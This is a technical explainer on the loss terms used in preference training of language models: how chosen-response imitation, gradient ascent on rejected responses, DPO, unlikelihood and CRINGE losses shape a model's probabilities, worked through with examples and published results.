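# Positive, negative and contrastive losses in the preference training of language models

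## What are the three training signals in a preference pair?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model according to judgments about which responses are better. The data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses to it, one of which a person or another AI model preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, written y_w for "winner", and the other is the rejected response, written y_l for "loser". Training can use a pair to make the chosen response more likely, to make the rejected response less likely, or to widen the gap in likelihood between them. Each aim has its own term in the loss, the number that training reduces.

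*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a question-and-answer format. Preference training mostly changes style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

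### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response tokens so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities add up to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

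The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and two hundred tokens at 0.8 each give a probability of about 4 in 10^20. Practitioners therefore use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is about −1.02 for the short response and −45 for the long one. The symbols z_w and z_l stand for the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses.

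Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of example responses, one token at a time. The examples may be unrelated to the preference data, but developers sometimes take them from the chosen responses in the pairs (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*). In that case, the model has trained on the chosen responses before preference training begins.

### Where the labels come from

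On-policy data consists of responses that the model in training wrote. Off-policy data consists of responses that other models or people wrote, or that developers fixed in advance. Lambert notes that researchers on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely than researchers on reinforcement learning, who require the data to come from the exact current version of the model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), for instance, counts responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model) as on-policy. Developers can also make a batch of on-policy pairs before training starts and mix it with off-policy pairs, which avoids the need to collect new judgments during training.

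Preference data can be far from on-policy, as it was for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models from 2025. According to Lambert, their developers took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model from the same family about a fiftieth of the size. They assumed that the larger model's answer would be better. The approach is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

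The label "chosen" means only that one response was preferred to the other. Both may be poor, so a loss that treats the chosen response as an example to imitate assumes more than the label shows. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, distinguish cases in which developers clearly want the chosen response to become more likely, such as answers from a much stronger model or human solutions to mathematics problems, from cases in which it is unclear whether its probability should rise or fall. In a pair sampled from a model still in training, for example, the chosen response may only be the less bad of the two.

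Feedback can also be a judgment of a single response, such as a user's thumbs-up or a program's finding that a sum is wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls this point-wise feedback, as opposed to pair-wise. It provides an absolute judgment that a pair lacks, but no direct comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

### The reference model and KL divergence

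Many methods compare the model in training with a frozen reference model, usually a copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. When the original model for a public dataset is not available, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) first trains a model on the chosen responses alone and uses the result as the reference.

The standard measure of how far the model has moved from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

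D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P puts more weight where Q puts little. If the reference model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.4 log 2 + 0.1 log ⅓ + 0, or about 0.17.

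In the older form of preference training, a separate reward model learns to score responses. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The constant β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

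### The three terms

In their simplest forms the terms are

- positive term: −log π(y_w | x) = −z_w
- negative term: +log π(y_l | x) = +z_l
- contrastive term: −log σ(βm), with m = (z_w − z_w^ref) − (z_l − z_l^ref)

Here π is the probability the model assigns, the superscript "ref" marks the reference model's log-likelihood for the same response, and m is the margin. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½.

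The positive term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches when the model gives that response probability one. The negative term reverses the sign of this loss and applies it to the rejected response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that the negative term has no lower bound and no target. Each hundredfold cut in the probability of the rejected response lowers the loss by another 4.6, however unlikely the response already is, and the term doesn't specify which response should replace it.

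Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed by comparing examples instead of scoring each one separately. The contrastive term above is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows.

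Very different changes in the model can increase the margin by the same amount. The margin grows by 10 if z_w rises by 10 and z_l stays the same, but also if z_w falls by 10 and z_l falls by 20. The loss is the same in both cases. Yuan and colleagues call this under-specification because the loss term specifies how the difference should change but not how the individual likelihoods should.

### Two directions and two weights

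The three terms look like three separate forces, but the calculus leaves room for only two. Training changes the model's parameters θ, the billions of numbers inside it, by small steps against the gradient of the loss, which is the list of the loss's rates of change with respect to each parameter. Take any loss that depends on the pair only through z_w and z_l. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, apply the chain rule to it and get

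−∇L = d_w ∇z_w − d_l ∇z_l, where d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and d_l = ∂L/∂z_l.

The vector ∇z_w is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-likelihood fastest, and ∇z_l is the same for the rejected response. Both depend on the current model and the text of the pair. The loss affects the update through two scalars. The chosen weight, d_w, scales the step that raises the chosen response's log-likelihood, and the rejected weight, d_l, scales the step that lowers the rejected response's.

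For the positive term the weights (d_w, d_l) are (1, 0), and for the negative term they are (0, 1). The contrastive term takes one more line of work. The derivative of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). Since m rises one for one with z_w and falls one for one with z_l, both weights come out the same:

d_w = d_l = βσ(−βm).

The contrastive term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, as the other two terms do. It adds only a rule that ties the two weights together. Wang and colleagues make the same point by rewriting the DPO loss as a positive term plus a negative term, both multiplied by the same weight, which is held constant during differentiation. The rewritten loss has the same gradient as the original.

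In the contrastive term, the two weights are always equal, and the margin changes only their size. With β = 0.1, both weights start at 0.05. They fall to about 0.012 when the margin reaches 20, and they are about 0.088 when the model orders a pair wrongly with a margin of −20. The weighting therefore works like a learning rate set separately for each pair, high where the model still has the order wrong and low where the gap is already wide. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

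The two weights can rise and fall together without being equal. SimPO, a contrastive loss, scores each response by its average log-likelihood per token. This divides each weight by the length of its response, so the shorter response gets the larger weight.

The two-weight form describes only one pair at one point in training. Different weights produce different models after the step, and the two directions then differ as well, so the same starting model can end up very different under different losses. The form also requires that the loss treat each response as a whole. The loss in *SLIME* (2026) combines a likelihood term on the chosen response, a regularising term on the rejected response and a margin term. The regularising term applies a nonlinear penalty to each token of the rejected response, so each token has its own weight and a single d_l no longer describes the update.

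### An example with three answers

The effect of each term is easy to compute for a model with only three possible answers. Suppose the chosen answer has probability 0.2, the rejected answer has 0.3, and a third answer, standing for all others, has 0.5. Training can change each answer's logit independently.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contains a short derivation of the gradient this calculation needs, that of a log-probability with respect to the logits. The log-probability of an answer is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Its gradient is therefore 1 for the answer's own logit and 0 for the others, minus each answer's probability. For the chosen answer this gives (1, 0, 0) − (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) = (0.8, −0.3, −0.5).

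A unit step on the positive term adds these amounts to the logits. To first order, the log-probability of each answer then changes by its own logit's change minus the average change over all three answers, weighted by their probabilities. That average is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.18, so the chosen answer gains 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. The negative term changes the logits by (0.2, −0.7, 0.5), with an average of 0.08. The full results are these:

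| Answer | Starting probability | Positive term | Negative term | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2 | +0.98 | +0.12 | +1.10 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | −0.12 | −0.78 | −0.90 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | −0.32 | +0.42 | +0.10 |

The positive term raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of everything else falls more than that of the rejected answer. The negative term lowers the rejected answer's logit, but it raises the logit of everything else (+0.42) far more than that of the chosen answer (+0.12). In terms of probability, about nine-tenths of what the rejected answer loses goes to everything else.

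A negative step raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for single tokens. When the penalised token is not the model's top candidate, the top candidate gets the largest increase. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern for a loss on the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The gradient of that loss has the penalised token's probability as an extra factor, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

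Whether this is harmful depends on the quality of the top alternative. If it is a good answer, the negative term reinforces it even though nobody labelled it. The result also depends on "everything else" being one high-probability answer. If its probability of 0.5 is instead split among five answers of 0.1 each, the same negative step gives the chosen answer +0.32 and each of the five +0.22. The chosen answer gains most because it is now the most likely answer apart from the rejected one.

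Adding the two terms with equal weight changes the logits by (1, −1, 0). Their effects on the third logit cancel, so the probability of everything else changes only because the probabilities must add up to one. Its log-probability changes by the rejected answer's probability minus the chosen answer's, here 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.10. It would fall if the chosen answer were the more likely of the two. The first step of the contrastive term is this same column multiplied by β/2, because both of its weights equal β/2 when the margin is zero.

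These figures are rates of change, so they are accurate only for small steps. A full unit step on the negative term leaves the chosen answer almost where it began, at 0.201, while everything else rises from 0.5 to 0.677. With the equal-weight sum, everything else rises at first, but a full step lowers it to 0.43.

### What changes when responses share parameters

No real model has a separate logit for each whole response. The same parameters produce every token of every response, so a step meant for one response moves the other too. Chen and colleagues describe the movement with two equations, in which the dot stands for the inner product of two gradients, a measure of how far they point the same way:

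change in z_w ∝ d_w ‖∇z_w‖² − d_l (∇z_w · ∇z_l)

change in z_l ∝ d_w (∇z_w · ∇z_l) − d_l ‖∇z_l‖²

The three-answer example is a special case. Its two gradients have squared lengths of 0.98 and 0.78 and an inner product of −0.12, as shown in the first two rows of the table. Because the inner product is negative, raising or lowering the probability of one answer moves the other's in the opposite direction.

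Chen and colleagues found that the inner product is typically positive when fine-tuning real models. Two responses to the same prompt tend to share a topic, language, format and many words, and Yuan and colleagues show that the inner product grows as the responses share more tokens. A positive inner product flips the sign of the side effect, so the positive term also raises the rejected response and the negative term also lowers the chosen one. If both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, a positive step changes (z_w, z_l) by (+1, +0.6) and a negative step changes them by (−0.6, −1). Their equal-weight sum is (+0.4, −0.4), so the margin still widens, but each term's side effect cancels 60% of the other's push.

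## What does training on the chosen response alone teach?

The positive term, −log π(y_w | x), is a sum of one loss per token. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the earlier tokens of the chosen response, even if it would have written different ones. The loss for the next token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient from the three-answer example applies at every position, so a training step pushes up the logit of the response's token in proportion to 1 − p.

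The push therefore fades as the model learns. A token with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, one at 50% gets 0.5, and one at 99% gets 0.01. The chosen weight d_w stays at 1, so the push fades because the gradient ∇z_w shrinks as the response becomes likely. This loss cannot fall below zero, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of methods that discard failed answers to a similar bound.

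The drawback of this stability is that the loss pushes hardest on the tokens the model rates least likely. Such a token may contain something the model needs to learn, or it may only reflect one writer's phrasing. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the usual loss with the loss −p, whose push is p(1 − p) and so almost vanishes for unlikely tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics solutions whose tokens already had an average probability of 0.81 under the model. The usual loss raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7%, and −p raised it to 36.5%. Keeping the usual loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%. On medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles made of text art, where it was about 0.01, the usual loss performed better.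 Pushing hardest on unlikely tokens seems to help when the subject is new to the model and to hurt when the model already knows most of it.

### Nearby wrong answers

The other tokens' logits fall in proportion to their probabilities, so the logits of a harmless synonym and a serious mistake fall by the same amount if the model gives them the same probability. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, call this "one-sided optimization power". Their example is the question of which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right and wrong answers differ only in the last token, which is "9" in the right answer and "11" in the wrong one.

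Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part of the sentence has probability 0.1, and the model then continues with "9" (right) at 0.4 or "11" (wrong) at 0.6. Training on the right answer might raise the shared part to 0.3 and the final "9" to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for "11". The probability of the whole right answer rises from 0.04 to 0.18, making it the more likely of the two. The probability of the wrong answer also doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12, because the rise in the shared part outweighs the fall in the last token.

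Shared parameters extend this effect to responses with different wording. In a pilot experiment for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses of HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people picked the better of two replies. During training, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose, and so did that of the rejected responses, which the model never trained on. Hong and colleagues describe the rejected responses as reaching a likelihood comparable to that of the chosen ones, and sometimes a higher one.

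Hong and colleagues attribute this result to the absence of any direct penalty on tokens outside the chosen response. The gradient suggests a more exact explanation, which is that the softmax does lower the probability of every competing token, but only at the positions the model trains on. After a rejected response diverges from the chosen one, its remaining tokens follow a different context, where training affects their probabilities only through shared parameters. The experiment is also old, and its model, OPT-350M, was small even for 2024. The model had no earlier training as an assistant, so much of the rise in the rejected responses' probability probably came from learning the dialogue style that both responses share. The finding led Hong and colleagues to add a mild penalty on the rejected response to the fine-tuning loss.

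### Keeping only the good answers

A model that perfectly imitates the chosen responses in preference pairs is still only as good as those responses. Suppose a model gives good and bad answers equally often, and developers sample two answers per prompt and choose the better one. Both answers are bad in a quarter of the pairs, so a quarter of the chosen responses are bad. A model that imitates them perfectly still gives a bad answer 25% of the time.

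Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a general formula for this ceiling. They measure improvement by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. When both responses in each pair come from the original model, perfect imitation of the preferred ones gives a win rate of

0.5 + 2 × Var(average preference).

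A response's average preference is its chance of beating a random response from the original model. The variance is taken over that model's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. In the example, good answers have an average preference of 0.75 and bad ones 0.25, counting ties as half, so the variance is 0.0625 and the win rate is 0.625. If all of a model's responses are equally good, the variance is zero and fine-tuning on the preferred ones gains nothing.

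A stricter filter raises the win rate that perfect imitation can reach. If a checker removes every bad answer in the example, perfect imitation gives only good answers and a win rate of 0.75, the highest possible against that opponent. Filtering, also called rejection sampling, is based on this idea. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. The discarded answers contribute no gradient, so they lose probability only because the kept answers gain it.

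Filtering is still common. *Aryabhata* (2025) trained a model for the mathematics section of an Indian entrance exam. It sampled four worked solutions per question and kept those that ended in the known correct answer. Training began with questions that had four correct solutions and moved gradually to those with one. *ActICL* (2026) filtered attempts by agents that use tools to gather material before they answer. It kept about 4,000 of each model's own attempts, all with valid tool calls and fully correct answers, and computed the loss only on tokens the model itself had written.

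This method is weak on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, four samples contain no correct solution in 81% of cases, and the question then drops out of training. Aryabhata's developers saved the questions with no correct solution for a later stage of reinforcement learning.

### Filtering compared with methods that use failures

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse a model performs when training ignores its wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each round used 1,024 problems, and the model wrote four answers to each problem for filtering and GRPO.

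RAFT, a filtering method, fine-tunes the model only on correct answers. RAFT++ also corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch of answers it wrote earlier. It multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and sets the gradient to zero once the ratio passes a limit.

The other methods also learn from wrong answers. Reinforce gives a correct answer a weight of +1 and a wrong one −1. GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same problem and divides by their standard deviation. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to estimate rewards. Iterative DPO repeatedly builds new preference pairs from the model's own answers. Accuracy is the average over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem:

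| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen 7B (%) | LLaMA 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and within 0.8 on the LLaMA model. It beat Reinforce on both, so adding wrong answers to the training data doesn't guarantee a better result. Xiong and colleagues suggest that judging a whole solution by its final answer may be too coarse, since a failed solution can contain many correct steps.

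They then removed parts of Reinforce's training data to find the source of GRPO's advantage. Dropping the problems on which all the sampled answers were wrong helped most. GRPO does this automatically, because every answer to such a problem has the average reward and therefore a weight of zero. A version of Reinforce that also dropped the problems with only correct answers reached 56.4% and 28.5%, about the same as GRPO. In both methods, wrong answers affect training only when the model also solved the same problem at least once.

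Accuracy rose faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO at first, but the gains slowed noticeably around the hundredth round, and RAFT++ finished with lower accuracy. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, also fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models. Two options at 50% each have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Progress under RAFT++ slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues think the model was no longer producing different lines of reasoning and so rarely found new correct solutions to learn from.

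The gradient is consistent with this explanation, since each step on a sampled correct answer takes probability from all the alternatives, including correct solutions that the model did not sample. The problem can also be reduced without training on wrong answers. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio in RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28 for the LLaMA model, entropy stayed steadier and later results improved.

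### When good examples are enough

The case for training only on good responses is strongest when the model can already produce similar ones. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses can work well if the best responses are already likely under the reference model. If they are unlikely, supervised training shifts probability too slowly, and it helps to train on fresh samples from the model or to lower the probability of bad responses.

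*What Matters in Data for DPO?* presents evidence that the chosen response matters most even in a contrastive method. Improving the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed changed DPO's results little, whereas better chosen responses consistently improved them. The paper also derives the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

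π(y | x) ∝ (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, then π_l and π_ref cancel and the result is π_w, which is also the target of fine-tuning on the chosen responses. But developers often use a much smaller β. A β of 0.1 raises the ratio π_w/π_l to the tenth power, which takes the result far beyond imitating the chosen responses.

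*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many acceptable answers, where each training example shows one of them. It proves that maximising likelihood works if the writer of the examples belongs to a small, known class Π of possible writers. If that writer is always correct, the trained model's error rate after m examples is at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability 1 − δ. With a million possible writers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 1%.

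The guarantee fails if the class only limits which answers count as correct and leaves open how the demonstrator picks among them. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two hypotheses: either only 0 is ever correct, or both always are. If the first is true, every example shows 0, which also fits the second. A model can then answer 0 on every training question and 1 on all others without losing likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that more examples need not solve this. They also give a learning rule that succeeds by choosing answers that many of the remaining hypotheses accept, which here means 0. The examples therefore contain enough information to learn from, even though maximising likelihood can fail. But their rule keeps a weight for every hypothesis, which is impractical for a large neural network. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows more generally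 that what a learner can learn from demonstrations depends on the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 hypotheses, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers a question can have.

Most preference datasets contain weaker examples than these theorems assume. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of example quality, using the number of bold section headings in a response as a simple measure of quality. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with nine headings raised the average to 24.6, while fine-tuning on responses with three lowered it to 4.4, and on responses with two, to 2.9.

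The same happened with general ability. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly. Even fine-tuning the model on its own most likely answers lowered the score to 62.7. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that two models trained only on UltraFeedback's chosen responses won less than 3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, while DPO won between about 5% and 17%. The paper's explanation is that the chosen responses are too mediocre to imitate.

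*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) notes that a single reference response is rarely the only good answer in open-ended writing. It reports that preference learning helped most on tasks where a judge can tell better answers from worse ones but cannot list everything that makes an answer good.

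## How can a model learn from a rejected response without breaking down?

Filtering discards failed answers, even though they can show a model which likely mistakes to avoid. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* provides some evidence that this information matters by separating the positive and negative halves of DPO's gradient. The negative half had no clear effect on the final outcome for prompts like those in the training data, but late in training it did affect the outcome for unfamiliar prompts. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

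The simplest way to use a rejected response is to minimise the negative term, +log π(y_l | x), alone. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. It can work for a few steps, but then tends to ruin the model.

### Gradient ascent

A step of gradient ascent on a rejected token with probability p lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p. This factor keeps supervised fine-tuning stable because it shrinks as the chosen token becomes more likely. When training pushes down a rejected token's probability, the factor grows, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.9 at 10% and 0.99 at 1%. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as positive feedback, in which each fall in the token's probability speeds up the next, and identifies it as the cause of collapse in models trained this way.

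The push cannot grow beyond 1, but it also never fades, which is a bigger problem. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier, gradient ascent keeps moving the parameters by a roughly constant amount per step, even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer. The parameters' distance from their starting point therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. The loss has no minimum at which this could stop, and because a language model's responses share parameters, the updates damage other responses too.

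Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning (removing the effect of particular training examples from a model). TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all of them, then must forget some and end up resembling a model that never saw them. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, it came closest to this goal at the sixth step of gradient ascent and then got much worse. When it had to forget 5%, its general abilities soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

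In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on harmless conversations while applying gradient ascent to about 7,000 harmful ones. Continuous ascent made the model stop generating text, so they weighted the ascent term by only 0.1 and reversed its sign whenever the loss on a harmful response rose above 1.0, which briefly trained the model towards that response again. If this loss is the usual average per token, the threshold corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%.

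Bhardwaj and Poria also dropped the harmful conversations after 200 steps, by which time the model had lost more than 1.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The finished model gave harmful answers in about 49% of attempts to provoke them, averaged over three ways of asking, compared with 48% for the original Vicuna and 42% for a version trained only on the harmless conversations. Bhardwaj and Poria suspect that unstable training added noise to the model. The version trained with the harmful conversations scored higher on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the rejected responses did have some value.

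### The unlikelihood loss

Four years earlier, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had introduced a loss whose push does fade. For an unwanted token of probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p).

The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), falls to its minimum of zero as the token's probability p approaches zero. In a softmax, p changes with the token's own logit at the rate p(1 − p). The ascent loss, log p, changes with p at the rate 1/p, so its derivative with respect to the logit is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. The unlikelihood loss changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p), so its derivative is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

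The unlikelihood push is thus p/(1 − p) times the ascent push. The two are equal when the token's probability is 0.5. At 0.01 the ratio is about a hundredth, so unlikelihood training has little effect on a token that is already unlikely. The same ratio applies to the other tokens' logits, so the two losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength.

The loss needs to act on each token separately. If p were the probability of the whole response, it would be 4 in 10^20 in the earlier two-hundred-token example. The push would be that same fraction of the ascent push, and a computer at ordinary precision would round 1 − p to exactly 1. Each token in that response has a probability of 0.8, so applying the loss token by token gives each one a push four times as large as the ascent push.

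The unlikelihood loss has a drawback for preference data because it can push hard against harmless tokens. Most tokens in a rejected response are ordinary words and grammar, and the model often rates these as most likely. For a harmless token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the token's logit has a size of 0.99 under the unlikelihood loss but only 0.01 under gradient ascent. The unlikelihood loss therefore works best when someone can identify the bad tokens.

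Welleck and colleagues could do so because they used it against repetition. Language models of the time often got stuck in loops. In one of their examples, a model listing the languages in a song wrote "Portuguese" over and over. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and, at each position, penalised the words that had already appeared in the context, except the correct next word. They added this token-level loss to the usual likelihood loss.

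They also fine-tuned models for 1,500 updates on a sequence-level version. In about half of the updates, the model wrote its own continuation of a passage, and the loss penalised words in repeated phrases. The other updates used the loss from the earlier training. The table shows what share of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates. Greedy search always takes the most likely next word, while beam search keeps the ten best partial continuations at each step.

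| Training | Greedy search (%) | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| Sequence-level fine-tuning | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| Both | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training with both versions of the loss together hardly changed the model's ability to predict real text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the combined model's continuations to those of the likelihood-only model in 82% of comparisons. The figure for the token-level loss alone was 57%, which was not statistically significant. Penalising mistakes in the model's own writing therefore seems to have mattered most. Sequence-level fine-tuning also cut the repeated share in GPT-2, an existing model, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

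Unlikelihood loss is unusually well suited to repetition because the penalised words were identifiable and the model gave them high probability, which is where the loss has a strong gradient. Welleck and colleagues also kept training on ordinary text throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how a model fares when trained on rejected text alone.

### Cringe: choosing a replacement token

Unlikelihood training does not specify which token should replace the bad one. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeats an objection from earlier work that the method may accidentally raise the probability of rare or poor tokens. The gradient partly supports this objection. Lowering the probability of a very likely token raises the probability of nearly all the others, but the most likely alternatives gain far more than the rare ones.

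Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, proposed choosing the replacement explicitly. At each position of a rejected response, their method takes the model's k most likely tokens apart from the rejected one and samples one of them by its probability. If s⁻ is the logit of the rejected token and s⁺ that of the sampled one, the loss is

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)).

The CRINGE loss compares each token of a rejected response with an alternative sampled from the model's top predictions. Its gradient pushes the rejected token's logit down and the alternative's logit up with equal strength, p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ and p⁺ are the probabilities of the rejected token and the alternative. The push therefore weakens as the rejected token becomes less likely. If the alternative has a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.375 when the rejected token's probability is 0.3, and about 0.02 when it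 is 0.01. The loss doesn't directly change any other logit, so the lost probability goes mainly to the alternative. Good examples keep the usual likelihood loss.

Adolphs and colleagues tested this on BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. A classifier judged whether its replies to toxic messages were safe and whether its replies in other conversations avoided contradictions:

| Training | Safe replies (%) | Replies without contradictions (%) |
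|---|---|---|
| Before training on bad examples | 59.4 | 79.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| Cringe, repeated | 99.9 | 96.5 |

The repeated version trains again on the model's own replies after a classifier has labelled them good or bad. In the safety test, the same classifier labelled the training replies and judged the final ones, which probably inflates the 99.9% score. Cringe also did better when a different toxicity detector judged the replies. The single-round version is a fairer comparison with unlikelihood training, and it still scored almost eight points higher on safety. In open-ended conversation the difference was small, with scores of 17.8 and 17.5 for overlap with human replies.

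The method relies on the model having a good alternative among its top predictions. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and did not test how the loss behaves with weaker models. The model also predicts the alternative from the rejected response's earlier tokens, so if the response went wrong in its first sentence, the most likely next tokens may continue the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues later adapted Cringe to preference pairs. Their pairwise version multiplies the likelihood loss on the chosen response and the Cringe loss on the rejected one by

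σ((b − M)/τ), with M = z_w − z_l.

This factor approaches zero once the chosen response is much more likely than the rejected one. The constant b sets how large the gap must be, and τ sets how gradually the loss switches off. The researchers trained Llama-7B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which another language model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Pairwise Cringe won 52.0% of comparisons after one round of training and 54.7% after two, while DPO won 50.2% and 53.6%. The factor made more difference than the choice between pairwise Cringe and DPO, since Cringe without it won only 45.9% after one round and 47.7% after two.

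### Negative preference optimisation

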